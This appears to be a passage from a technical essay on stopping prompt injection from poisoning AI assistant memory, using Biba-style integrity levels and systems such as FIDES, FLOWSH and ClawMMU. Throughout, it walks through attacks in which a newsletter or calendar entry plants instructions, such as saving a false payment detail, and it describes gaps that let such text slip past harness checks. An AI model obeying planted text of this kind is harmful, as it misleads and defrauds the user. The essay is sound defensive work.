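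The medium-integrity process checks a page's security zone before loading it. If the user opens a trusted site, that process starts a separate browser process at medium integrity. This is safe only if the site is trustworthy, because an attacker who planted harmful code on it could reach a browser running at medium integrity.

Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* suggests adding a site to the trusted list as a quick way to fix features that Protected Mode has broken, and advises against turning the mode off entirely. But trusting a site has much the same effect for that site, since all its pages then run at medium integrity even if only one feature needed the extra rights.

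Microsoft took the intranet zone out of Protected Mode in Internet Explorer 8. According to Microsoft's *Event 1047*, intranet pages now ran at medium integrity, with the user's ordinary rights. Many people can usually add content to an organisation's internal sites, so this change meant trusting all of them not to post anything harmful.

The browser could also start at the wrong integrity level by accident. Silbey and Brundrett mention that many toolbar installers closed Internet Explorer and reopened it to show the new toolbar. The installers ran with administrator rights, so the reopened browser inherited them and ran at high integrity with Protected Mode off. A person who had just added a toolbar might then browse the web with more rights than before.

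### Limits of the protection

Protected Mode restricts what the browser can change, but places few limits on what it can read. A low-integrity process can open any file the user's account can read, including her private documents. It can also connect to network services and, in some cases, authenticate to them as the user. An attacker who took over the browser could therefore copy her documents and send them elsewhere without breaking any integrity rule.

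A low process can also attack a higher one through objects that both of them use. Russinovich describes a *squatting attack* in Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*:

1. Malicious code at low learns that a higher program will open a block of shared memory with a particular name.
2. It creates that block first and fills it with harmful data.
3. The higher program opens the block, and if it doesn't check the data properly, it may run the attacker's code at its own level.

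Russinovich calls the attack sophisticated because the user must start programs in a particular order and the attacker must know the internals of one of them. But because the attack is possible at all, he concludes that integrity levels are not a *security boundary*, which he defines as a wall that code and data can't pass through unless a security policy permits it. He says the same of Protected Mode, where Microsoft left some openings so that old software would work and the browser would be easy to use.

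Microsoft treats a way through a security boundary as a security bug. Russinovich explains that a way around integrity levels does not count as one, however easy it is or however much damage it could do, because integrity levels are not a security boundary. He recommends separate user accounts for people who want one.

Microsoft's overview also says the integrity mechanism was not intended as an application sandbox, a confined space for running untrusted programs. Microsoft's *Security Improvements in Internet Explorer for Windows Vista* calls Protected Mode "defense-in-depth", an extra layer in case the others fail. Friedman uses the same term, although he also refers loosely to a "security boundary" between the browser's low and medium stores.

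Microsoft's narrower claim is more convincing. An attacker who takes over a browser running at low integrity cannot put a program in the user's Startup folder, where it would run at every login, without first finding a second weakness, such as a faulty broker, or persuading the user to approve something. This barrier is useful, but Microsoft's argument is based on the design, like Fraser's for LOMAC, and doesn't show how often Protected Mode stopped real attacks.

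### What replaced Protected Mode

Windows 7 kept integrity levels, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes the underlying technologies as relatively unchanged.

Windows 8 added Enhanced Protected Mode in 2012 (Sobrier, 2012, *Internet Explorer Protected Mode In Windows 8*), partly in response to the lack of limits on reading. The mode uses an AppContainer, a more tightly confined environment for running a program. Microsoft's *Security features and IEAK 11* says the mode further restricts an attacker's access to personal information.

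The new mode also caused compatibility problems. Microsoft's *Understanding Enhanced Protected Mode* explains that Internet Explorer 10 on the desktop still ran web pages in 32-bit processes by default because many add-ons needed them. Users had to tick a box to turn on Enhanced Protected Mode and get the better-protected 64-bit processes.

Microsoft has since retired Internet Explorer 11 and permanently disabled it on some versions of Windows 10 through an update to its successor, Edge. Protected Mode is now mostly of historical interest, but integrity levels appear to remain part of Windows in 2026. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, a reference page for Windows developers that carries a notice from 2024, describes them in the present tense. According to the page, Windows has the same four main levels as Vista, treats unlabelled objects as medium integrity, and by default prevents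 processes from writing to objects at a higher level. The page also says that low-integrity processes cannot get access to a process in an AppContainer.

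## Lowering an assistant session after it reads web pages or email

The proposed rule for assistants resembles LOMAC more than Windows, because it lowers a session's level when it reads something untrusted. Since 2025 several research groups have applied the same idea to *agents*, assistants that carry out tasks by calling tools. Their tests mostly concern payments, messages and files rather than saved memories, but they show what demotion prevents and what its drawbacks are.

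### The session as the subject

The subject in Biba's sense is the session. The language model would be a poor choice because it serves many sessions at once, and reading changes the context rather than the model. When a tool returns a web page or an email, the harness adds the text to the context, so every tool result is a read. The harness is also the reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's model to agents in the same way. Untrusted data lowers the language model's effective integrity, after which the model may not authorise a high-integrity action.

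Demotion suits a language model better than it suits an ordinary program. A stranger's message can take over a web server only if the server has a bug, and most servers handle most messages correctly. Fraser demoted all of these servers because LOMAC couldn't detect which ones had been taken over. A message can take over a language model without a bug, because developers trained the model to follow instructions in text. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that current models don't separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably fixes this.

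A language model computes each output from its whole context, so if an assistant reads a newsletter and then writes a note about the user's diet, the harness can't rule out that the newsletter affected the note. An ordinary program can avoid this problem by keeping a stranger's message in a variable that its other calculations never use.

Reading a web page or email usually won't have compromised the assistant, so demotion will lower many sessions that nobody has successfully attacked. When Narisetty and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, without any defence, it carried out 58% of the instructions planted in tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service, but none of those planted in a set of office tasks.

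Self-revocation does less damage in an assistant than in a Linux program. It could leave the program with a half-written file, but an assistant normally saves a memory in one request, and the harness accepts or refuses the whole note.

### Tracking the level

The harness needs a level for everything that enters the context:

| What enters the context | Level |
|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the user's typed words | High |
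| Web pages, outside email and search results | Low |
| Text the user pasted, or that a link placed in her message box | Low |
| The model's own output | The session's level when the model wrote it |
| Saved memories, files and summaries | The level stored with them |

Narisetty and colleagues warn that labels are wrong from the start if someone tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, therefore labels pasted text as untrusted. The harness can do this only if it can tell pasted text from typed text.

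The algorithm itself is short:

```
when a session starts:
    level = HIGH

before an item enters the context:
    level = min(level, label(item))

when the model writes an output or a request:
    label(output) = level

when the model requests a write:
    if label(target) > label(request): refuse
    else: write, and store label(request) with the data
```

The harness lowers the level before the model sees the new text, just as LOMAC demoted a process before returning control to it. Here is the newsletter example, with a new session at the end:

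| Step | Event | Session level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of the newsletter | High |
| 2 | The model asks the harness for the email | High |
| 3 | The harness adds the newsletter to the context | Low |
| 4 | The model writes the summary and asks to save the false payment note; the harness refuses | Low |
| 5 | The user says she is vegetarian and asks the assistant to remember it | Low |
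| 6 | The model asks to save the vegetarian note; the harness refuses | Low |
| 7 | The user opens a new chat and repeats her request | High |
| 8 | The model asks to save the vegetarian note; the harness saves it | High |

The user's message at step 5 is high-integrity, but the minimum of low and high is low, so nothing she types can raise the session again. The session might also drop before step 3 if the assistant has to search the inbox for the newsletter, because the results will contain subject lines that strangers wrote.

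The label belongs to each request because a model can issue several tool calls in one output. Suppose one output includes requests to open the newsletter and to save the vegetarian note. The model wrote both requests before it saw the newsletter, so the note is still high-integrity, even if the newsletter arrives before the harness saves the note.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, is the most thorough early study of this approach. It describes two kinds of *planner*, the part of the harness that decides what the model sees and passes on its tool calls. The basic planner keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it with every message, much like the algorithm above. The main system, FIDES, tries to avoid lowering the conversation at all.

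Their notation reverses Biba's order. They write T ⊑ U, which puts trusted data (T) below untrusted data (U), and they combine labels with a *join*, written ⊔, which picks the higher of the two. So T ⊔ U = U, where this section's algorithm has min(high, low) = low. In both notations, one untrusted message makes the conversation untrusted. The later papers from the same group also use this reversed order.

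Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. A *consequential* call, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if the model requested it in a trusted context. A second policy protects confidentiality by letting data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

FIDES builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. With FIDES, the newsletter session would go like this:

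1. The main model asks for the newsletter. The harness stores the body and returns a name such as `#read_emails_0`.
2. The main model asks a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. The harness stores the answer in a second variable.
3. The main model writes a reply containing the second variable's name, and the harness fills in the summary for the user to read.
4. The user mentions her diet. The main model has never seen the newsletter, so the session is still high and can save the note.

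The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't issue save requests. The instruction could still distort the summary. Costa and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that only change what the user reads, such as a planted line praising a particular hotel.

The main model can *inspect* a variable if it needs the contents to decide what to do next. FIDES then adds the contents to the context and lowers the label, so the low-water-mark rule still applies whenever the model reads something untrusted. Alternatively, the harness can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list, and the policy can let the main model read that answer without losing its rights. An attacker might still cause a wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

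A memory policy for FIDES would need to check the text of a note as well as the request to save it. A trusted model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, and the rule that Costa and colleagues tested for consequential calls ignored the labels of the arguments. Under a similar rule, the main model could copy a payment address from the newsletter into memory while the session stayed at high integrity.

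### Refuse the read, lower the session, or hand the text over

Costa and colleagues tested their planners on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. They then paired every user task with every attack in the same environment, with injected text written by an attacker who knew the agent's tools.

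With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Hiding text in variables was therefore not sufficient by itself, because the model could still inspect the text and then act on it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few, but on inspection these were mostly blocked calls or actions that the policy allowed.

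The same experiment gives a rough comparison of three designs. The closest to refusing the read is a planner that hides all untrusted text and never lets any model look at it, although it can pass the text along unread. The basic planner lowers the session. FIDES hands the text to a quarantined model that starts with no rights to lose, much as Protected Mode gave web pages to a browser process that started low. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each completed with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 when nobody was attacking:

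| Treatment of untrusted text | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read it, with no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| Never read it | 26.0 | 4.0 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Read it and lower the session | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| Hand it to a quarantined model (FIDES) | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Never reading untrusted text, as strict integrity requires, does worst on average. Costa and colleagues also found that the model reached some of its successes by guessing, for example by assuming that the only payment on January 1 was for a New Year's gift.

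Demotion restricts the agent much more in some environments than in others. The effect is small in travel, where many tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, but severe in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy forbids any payment once the model has read the file. FIDES also performs poorly on some of these tasks. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depends on what the untrusted text contains.

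A rule that covers only memory would not restrict payments, so it should interrupt far fewer tasks than these policies did, but it would also protect much less.

Even with its policy checks off, FIDES completed about 6 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic planner with o1, and about 24 points fewer with the less capable GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables. FIDES reports each refusal to the model as text, so the model can carry on with the rest of the task, whereas many Unix programs couldn't continue after a refusal.

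Web pages make handing over harder because a single page can mix the site's own text with a stranger's. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) have trusted sites label the parts of their own pages. On a shop's page, the agent can see the price while the harness hides the customer reviews behind variables. They built 28 linked test websites and assumed the worst case, that an attacker controls whatever a model writes after reading untrusted text. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But this only works if real sites add the labels, and an assistant that can't count on them has to treat the whole page as low-integrity.

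For saving memories, handing the text over works better when the user wants something self-contained, such as a summary. In a longer conversation about the newsletter, the main model will probably need to read the text itself, and the session's integrity level will then drop anyway. Demotion is also much simpler to add, since the harness only has to keep one value and the model can work as before.

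### Letting the model plan around the label

The FIDES planner didn't tell the model the policies, so the model sometimes lost rights unnecessarily. In one Slack task it listed all the channels, whose names were untrusted, although the user had already specified one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called Prudentia, which shows the model the labels and the policy for each tool. Before revealing a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

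Prudentia also lets the user *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. If she doesn't endorse it, revealing the email lowers the session permanently.

Kolluri and colleagues counted how often each agent needed a person's permission on AgentDojo. The first agent in the table is an ordinary one that asks before every consequential action. The results are for GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

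| Agent | Interventions in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Session lowered on reading | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% |

For agents that already ask before they act, demotion saves work because the harness can skip the question while the session is still high-integrity. But ChatGPT and Claude's app both save some memories without asking, so a memory rule would add interruptions for them.

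The planning helps considerably, but it requires the model to read more text. On the office tasks with o4-mini, Prudentia read about 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, compared with 9,800 for FIDES and 5,500 for the basic planner, although most of these were repeated text that costs less to process.

Endorsement is the weak point in protecting memory. The tests assumed that people would spot and stop harmful actions, so they don't measure how often someone would endorse a newsletter containing a hidden instruction. If the user in the example endorsed one, the session would stay at high integrity and the harness would save both notes. Endorsing only the sentence she wants to keep would be much safer than endorsing the whole email.

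### Following the level into commands and files

Many agents can also run shell commands, and a command may read files or web pages that never appear in the context. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, extend the same labels to commands and name LOMAC as a similar system, though one concerned only with integrity. FLOWSH handles a command in these steps:

1. It starts the command with the session's current label.
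2. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file that the command, or any program it launches, opens. A proxy records every server they contact. FLOWSH lowers the command's label to match.
3. It keeps the command's changes to files in a separate layer, so the real files stay as they were.
4. When the command ends, it compares the final label with the policy for each changed file. It then applies all the changes, or asks the user to accept or reject them together.
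5. It stores the final label with the changed files and attaches it to the command's output.

The separate layer avoids a problem that LOMAC had. A command that reads low-integrity data partway through can still finish, and FLOWSH never leaves a real file half-changed because of a refusal.

Linux now has a standard place to store labels with files, so FLOWSH doesn't need LOMAC's list of paths. If a low session saves a web page to a file, a later conversation that reads the file will become low too. FLOWSH also lowers the label of any unprotected file that a low command changes, as in Biba's low-water mark for objects. It doesn't prevent the labels of ordinary working files from sinking over time. The policy requires a high label for protected files, such as those that run code when a program starts.

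Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks, running each three times. They compared it with a permissive setup that allowed every operation but asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. FLOWSH needed fewer approvals per completed task (1.2 versus 6.7) but completed fewer runs (88% versus 96%). They also tried 19 attacks under the same worst-case assumption as SPIDES. With nobody available to give approval, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attack runs in which the planted text reached a model, while every attack succeeded against the permissive setup.

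Without approvals, FLOWSH completed 59% of the ordinary runs. It finished all 18 that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and private data. Many of those failures came from rules about sending private data to outside servers, which a memory rule wouldn't include. The 6 successful runs came from only two tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often demotion alone interferes.

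### What counts as a fresh start

A new session is high only if everything in its first context is high, including any text that the harness carries over from an old chat. That text is probably most often a summary, since many harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary that the model writes. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a design that nobody has yet implemented, gives every summary the lowest level among its inputs and identifies this rule as Biba's low-water mark. In its example, an agent summarises a forged invoice that asks for all future payments to go to a new account. The summary may read like the agent's own notes, but it keeps the invoice's level, so weeks later the harness refuses to pay an account taken from the summary.

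Deleting the newsletter from the context doesn't restore the session either, because the replies the model wrote after reading it are still there. Going back to a point before the newsletter arrived works if the harness also removes everything that came later.

A session must resume at the level it had when it stopped, so the harness has to save the level with the conversation. Hu and colleagues add a safeguard for sources that turn out to be malicious. Each source has a counter, which goes up when the user revokes the source, and each summary records the counters of everything it came from. If the user reports the invoice as forged, its counter goes from 0 to 1, and the harness stops trusting the summary that recorded 0. The current counters stay outside saved sessions, so reopening an old session can't make the summary valid again.

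Some assistants pass part of a task to a *sub-agent*, a second session with its own context. Integrity levels must carry over in both directions. If a low session writes the sub-agent's instructions, the sub-agent starts low, just as a new process under LOMAC started at its parent's level. If a sub-agent reads the web and reports back, its report is low and lowers the session that reads it. A harness that sends a sub-agent to browse and then puts its report into the main context therefore gains no integrity from the separation. FIDES gains some because it keeps the quarantined model's answer out of the main model's context unless the main model requests it.

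*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these labels can be lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read, and that treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, developed by Siddiqui and others, which looks for the messages that influenced an output and generates the output again from those alone. A harness could write the vegetarian note this way from the user's own message, which would be a small fresh start that she never notices. The method wouldn't work for "remember the second one", because the meaning depends on the newsletter.

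### Loading memory is a read

Saved memories enter the context as text, so loading them is a read like any other. If the harness loads notes m₁, …, mₙ when a session starts, the session's first level is:

level(session) = min(high, level(m₁), …, level(mₙ))

One low-integrity note among a hundred makes the session low before the user has typed anything. LOMAC likewise lowered an ordinary user's shell when the shell read its settings from her home directory. If a newsletter lowers the session, the user can open a new chat to start high again. That doesn't work for a low note, because each new chat loads it again. Until someone removes the note or stops loading it, no session can save anything to high-integrity memory.

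If the harness ignored the note's level, it would make the opposite mistake of starting the new session high and treating the attacker's sentence as the user's own. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) states the requirement: "Taint marks must persist across sessions." Costa and colleagues' formal model gives stored data a label that covers everything used in writing it. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches the label to the memory entry so that it survives each change of session. It also protects the label cryptographically, since an attacker who could edit the store might otherwise relabel an entry.

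Narisetty and colleagues treat all saved memory as untrusted. This is safe, but combined with demotion it would lower every session that uses memory and prevent the user from adding to memory. The harness needs an integrity level for each entry and a rule for handling low-integrity entries.

An assistant can load only the high-integrity entries at the start of a session and open a low-integrity one when the user asks for it. Internet Explorer similarly did not read its low-integrity stores outside Protected Mode. *PerMIT* instead gives the planning model a reference to an untrusted entry without its text. If the user reads the exact words and confirms them, the system makes a new trusted copy without changing the original's label.

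Memories saved before the harness began tracking levels have no label. If the harness treats them as high, any note that an attacker has planted becomes trusted. If it treats them as low, every session that loads them starts low, and the user would have to review her old memories before she could save a new one. FLOWSH's example configuration treats unlabelled files as untrusted, whereas Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES treats data as trusted when a label is forgotten. Treating old memories as low seems better, because the user reviews them only once and a planted note can last for years.

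## Refusing a lowered session's writes to persistent stores

Lowering a session protects nothing unless the harness runs a check before every change to a store that later sessions will read.

### The write check

The harness compares the integrity level of the request with that of the store it would change, and refuses the write if the store's level is higher. The check uses neither the note's content nor the model's judgment of whether the note is safe.

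In the newsletter example, the rule therefore blocks both the false payment detail and the vegetarian preference. The user loses the preference, which she wanted saved, because the rule compares integrity levels and ignores what the notes say.

Biba counted any change that a later reader could notice as a modification, so the check has to cover edits and deletions too. If the user's memory contains the note "never pay anyone new without asking me", an attacker would gain more by having the model delete it than by adding a false note. This means a lowered session can't delete a note at the user's request either, but she can still delete it herself on a settings page, since that request doesn't go through the model.

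The check can sit in the memory tool or in the storage underneath it. Das and colleagues put it in the tool. When their email assistant opens the inbox, the harness sets a flag, and the function that updates the list of saved notes does nothing for the rest of the session. This is enough for an assistant that has no other way to change the list. A coding agent could change the same file with an ordinary shell command, so its harness has to check which file will change, as FLOWSH does.

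The function in that email assistant also fails silently, so the model may well tell the user that it has saved her preference, and she will learn otherwise only when it acts against that preference. FIDES instead reports each refusal to the model as text. Biba's MITRE report generally requires that a subject invoking another not be told whether the request succeeded. This makes sense when the invoked subject has lower integrity, because its answer could carry bad data upwards. A refusal goes from the trusted harness down to a low session, so reporting it does not harm integrity.

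The harness should also show the user a notice of the refusal, in fixed wording and outside the model's reply, because anything a lowered model writes about the refusal is also low-integrity. Hidden text in the newsletter could make the model write that memory is faulty and that the user should copy a certain sentence into a new chat. If she types it there, the harness will treat it as her own.

### The stores the check must cover

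Saved memories are only the most obvious kind of persistent store.

| Store | How text gets in | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The model asks to save a note | The harness loads the notes into a new session |
| Summaries of past chats | A background process writes them | The harness loads them in the same way |
| Instruction files | The model edits them like other files | The harness loads them as standing instructions |
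| Search index | The harness indexes pieces of each conversation | The harness looks up pieces that resemble the user's message |
| Ordinary files and calendars | The model edits them as part of its work | A later session opens them |

Instruction files need the strictest protection, because the harness presents their contents as instructions to obey. Saved notes can gain similar authority. Das and colleagues point out that harnesses often put memories in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and which models learn to trust highly. A sentence from a stranger's email can therefore influence the model more as a memory than it did as an email. As a memory, it also gets past defences that check only tool results for planted instructions.

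When memory is a search index, there may be no save request to refuse. In one system that Das and colleagues tested, the harness split conversations into 512-character pieces and added the eight closest matches to the context for each new message. Their version of the rule stops indexing for the rest of the session once the assistant opens the inbox. Without it, a planted instruction can be stored among thousands of fragments, and the user has no list of notes to check for it.

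The harness can't refuse every write to ordinary files, since the user may have asked the assistant to read web pages and write a report about them. It can allow the write and treat the file as low-integrity when a later session opens it. The same treatment suits calendars, because strangers can put text there by sending invitations. In one of the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, a calendar event's description contained an instruction to forward a security code from the user's email to an outside address, but the agent, a small open model, ignored it.

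So a store is safe if the harness either refuses writes to it from a lowered session or treats its contents as low-integrity. If the harness does neither, text written by a lowered session will later load as if the user had written it.

### Memories written after the session ends

LOMAC checked system calls, so it missed changes to memory-mapped files, which a process could make without one. An assistant that creates memories in the background has a similar gap:

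1. The session reads the newsletter and falls to low. The harness refuses the false payment note.
2. The conversation ends, and the harness keeps the transcript. It contains the newsletter and also the model's refused request, already worded as a memory.
3. A background process reads the transcript later, looking for things worth remembering. It has permission to write to memory.
4. It saves the false payment detail. The harness allows this, because it never lowered the background process.

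OpenAI uses such a process for ChatGPT. Codex, the company's coding agent, also builds memories from earlier sessions, called threads. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Memories*, lists a setting that prevents a thread from being used for memories until it has been idle for six hours.

Biba's rules close the gap if the harness treats the background process as a subject with its own level. Under his invocation rule, a subject may not invoke a more trusted one, and he counted even a signal that wakes another process as an invocation. If the end of a low session starts the background process, the process must therefore start low. If a timer starts it instead, the session hasn't invoked anything, but the process still falls to low when it reads the transcript.

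A process that reads hundreds of conversations together falls to the level of the lowest one, so a single newsletter would make the whole summary low-integrity. The harness could process each conversation separately or leave out the low ones. Leaving them out amounts to strict integrity for the background process, which can't read low-integrity conversations but can still write to persistent stores. Strict integrity was a poor fit for the assistant itself, but it works much better here because nobody is waiting for the process to summarise a newsletter. The user loses whatever the process might have learned from the excluded conversations, which could be most of her conversations if she has her assistant read email every day.

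### Whether Biba's theorem carries over

Biba proved that under low-water-mark, low-level data can't reach a higher-level object through any chain of reads and writes. His proof uses only the levels at each step and doesn't depend on what the subject does between reading and writing, so it also applies when the subject is a language model. Narisetty and colleagues note that software seeing only a model's tool calls can't observe how the model turned untrusted text into a tool argument. Giving the whole session one level makes this observation unnecessary, which is an advantage over tracking individual pieces of text.

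The proof requires the harness to check every access. A harness can do this for the tools it runs itself, and background processes can come under the same rules. Shell commands need a monitor like FLOWSH's. The user can also bypass the check. If she reads a false claim in the summary and types it into a new chat, the claim moves from low to high integrity, because Biba's model doesn't assign a level to what she remembers.

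Biba also assumed that accesses happen one at a time. The harness can handle parallel tool calls in one session by labelling each request with the level at which the model wrote it. When two sessions share a store, one could read a note while the other is halfway through replacing it. To prevent this, the harness has to finish one operation before it starts the next, and store each label together with its text so that the two always match. Databases have long supported both, so the assumption is easy to meet.

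The labels must also be right, which is the hardest condition to meet. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed under-specified how labels are assigned. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes that the harness label each text by the channel it arrived through, never by the text itself. This prevents text on a web page from setting its own label, but a trusted channel can still carry untrusted text. A shop's order database might count as a trusted tool, even though customers typed the delivery notes in it. Louck's design treats a tool's output as untrusted if anything untrusted went into the call, but that wouldn't help with delivery notes already in the database.

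The theorem's guarantee can fail when a label is lost, even if nobody attacks the labels. Suppose the lowered session writes the false payment detail to a scratch file, which the harness labels low. A conversion tool then copies the file into another format without the label. If the harness treats unlabelled files as trusted, as Narisetty and colleagues say FIDES does, the next session can read the copy, stay high, and save the detail to memory. The harness applied the rule correctly to the labels it had, but a stranger's text still moved from low to high. If the harness instead treats unlabelled files as low, the worst result is that a session loses its write access unnecessarily.

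The remaining assumption is that a subject doesn't corrupt data on its own. A language model sometimes does, by misstating what the user said or making something up, and the labels on its inputs don't show when this has happened.

The theorem therefore applies to the stores that the harness controls, provided that missing labels default to low. It guarantees that a stranger's text can't get into high-level memory unless a person or an exempt program puts it there. The assistant's memory could still contain false entries for other reasons.

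### Refusing a note or storing it as low

The harness could instead save a lowered session's notes with a low label and deal with them later. This is open to Biba's two objections to lowering object levels, that everything ends up at the lowest level and that nothing prevents an improper change.

The first objection is much weaker if each note is a separate object, because a session that creates a new low note doesn't lower any existing object. The ordinary low-water-mark policy already allows this write, since the session and the note are both low.

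But many memory systems don't keep notes separate. Das and colleagues tested Mem0, a popular memory library in which a model extracts facts from each turn of a conversation and reconciles them with stored ones by merging duplicates and resolving contradictions. Suppose memory holds the user's genuine payment details and a lowered session supplies different ones. If the library combines the two, either low data has changed a high entry or the high entry has become low. To avoid both, the harness would have to reconcile low notes only with other low notes, in effect keeping two memories, as Internet Explorer kept two caches.

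The second objection still stands, because the false note is now in the store and something has to stop it from doing harm later.

| | Refuse the write | Store it as low |
|---|---|---|
| False payment note | Never reaches memory | Stays in memory until someone removes it |
| Vegetarian note | Lost unless the user repeats it in a new session | Saved, but loading it lowers the later session |
| What the harness must get right | The level at the time of the write | The level at the write, and every later read |

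Refusing the write is simpler to build correctly because the harness has nothing to track afterward. Storing the note with a low label keeps more of what the user wanted to save, but a mistake in handling labels months later could still let a trusted session load the attacker's note. Storing is worthwhile mainly if the harness can use low notes without lowering every session that loads them.

### ClawMMU

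Hu and colleagues try to do this in ClawMMU, a design they have not built. They named it after the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions each time the program uses a computer's memory. For each piece of an assistant's memory, ClawMMU attaches a record of its owner, the tasks that may use it, its sources, and its *authority*, which determines what the content may justify.

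Authority works like an integrity level. The lowest level is Evidence, for content such as web pages, which the model may read but can't use to justify an action. The highest is Policy, for the user's own messages and other content she has approved. Preferences, such as a favourite airline, come in between.

The harness checks these records at four points:

1. **Entering the context.** New content gets its authority from its source. The newsletter enters as Evidence.
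2. **Going into storage.** A saved note gets the lowest authority among everything that went into it.
3. **Coming back from storage.** The note returns with the authority it was saved with, unless the user has since revoked one of its sources.
4. **Driving an action.** When the model calls a tool, each important value, such as the payee, must come from content with enough authority.

Hu and colleagues treat the model as an input to everything it writes, and give it the lowest authority because planted text can steer it. Every note the model saves is therefore labeled Evidence, even if the session has read only the user's words. Only the user can raise a note's authority, by approving it directly or in advance.

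For memory, this removes self-revocation, because a session never has the right to write trusted notes and so can't lose it. In this respect, ClawMMU is closer to Protected Mode, where the browser started low, than to LOMAC.

In the newsletter example, ClawMMU saves both notes as Evidence. Weeks later, the model reads them and looks for a restaurant with vegetarian dishes. When it tries to pay the bill, the harness traces the payee to the newsletter and refuses unless the user approves. This is better for her than refusing both notes, because she doesn't have to repeat her preference and the attacker still gets nothing.

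This requires a reviewed list for each tool that marks every argument as one to check or as safe to take from any source. A restaurant's name might reasonably be marked safe, for example, but a payee should be checked. The harness refuses calls that use an argument missing from the list. Hu and colleagues consider the main remaining risk to be an argument wrongly marked as safe.

ClawMMU also controls only the values that the model passes to tools, not the model's decisions, so a planted note saying that the user prefers a certain company could still affect the advice she gets. Microsoft found that companies have already attempted roughly this. A rule that refused the write would keep such a note out of memory whenever the session's label was correct.

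The low-water mark applies again when the user grants permissions in advance, for example to pay her rent every month. Such a permission works only if nothing untrusted has entered the context that proposes the payment. Otherwise, she has to approve that exact payment. A note the model wrote is Evidence, so loading the vegetarian note before she has approved it would presumably suspend the rent permission too. Hu and colleagues plan to measure how often users would have to approve something, and whether the design is practical depends heavily on how often that is.

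Two other designs put similar limits on stored text. In Louck's TMA-NM, neither outside text nor the agent's own notes can trigger actions, though the agent can use its notes as information. An untrusted value can drive an action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that particular action. *PerMIT* lets a value reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or confirmed that exact text for that tool. The confirmation also covers later uses, so if the user once approved an attacker's account number for the payment tool, the agent could pay that account again without asking.

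### Exceptions for wanted notes

If the harness refuses all writes from a lowered session, it needs another way to save what the user wants kept. Two possible exceptions come from the operating systems, and Das and colleagues tested a third.

A small trusted program can copy certain kinds of data upwards, as LOMAC's `pump` did with network settings and a date-checking function could do with the concert date. This would be a bad way to save payment details, because a false account number has the same format as a genuine one. The exception suits facts that do little damage if wrong.

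A broker can ask the user before saving a note, as Internet Explorer's broker did before saving a file. The harness would show her the exact text of the note and what the session had been reading. It shouldn't rely on the model to describe the note, since a lowered model could describe it falsely. A user who has just asked the assistant to remember that she is vegetarian would understand why the question appeared, while one who had only asked for a summary might be suspicious of a question about saving payment details.

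Narisetty and colleagues warn that such requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The danger is greatest for assistants that save notes without being asked. If the harness prompts the user to approve six trivial notes in an evening, the user will probably approve the seventh without reading it.

The third exception, which Das and colleagues call "user-prompt-only", builds memory only from what the user typed. The harness stores or extracts facts from her messages and leaves out the assistant's replies and all tool output. It therefore saves the vegetarian preference she typed but not the payment detail, and she doesn't have to answer any questions or open a new chat.

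This works when the harness does the saving, but not when the model writes the note and passes it to a memory tool, because hidden text in the newsletter can change what the model passes. Das and colleagues leave that combination out of their tests because they consider it impossible to enforce soundly. A harness with such a tool could let the model request a save but store the user's own message instead of the model's wording. An injected instruction might still get the model to choose a misleading message, such as a joke, but it couldn't add new text.

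The exception also limits what an assistant can remember. If it draws up a plan covering several weeks, it can't recall the plan later, because the user didn't write it. The harness must also leave out any text that a link has put in the user's message box, or whoever made the link could write to memory directly.

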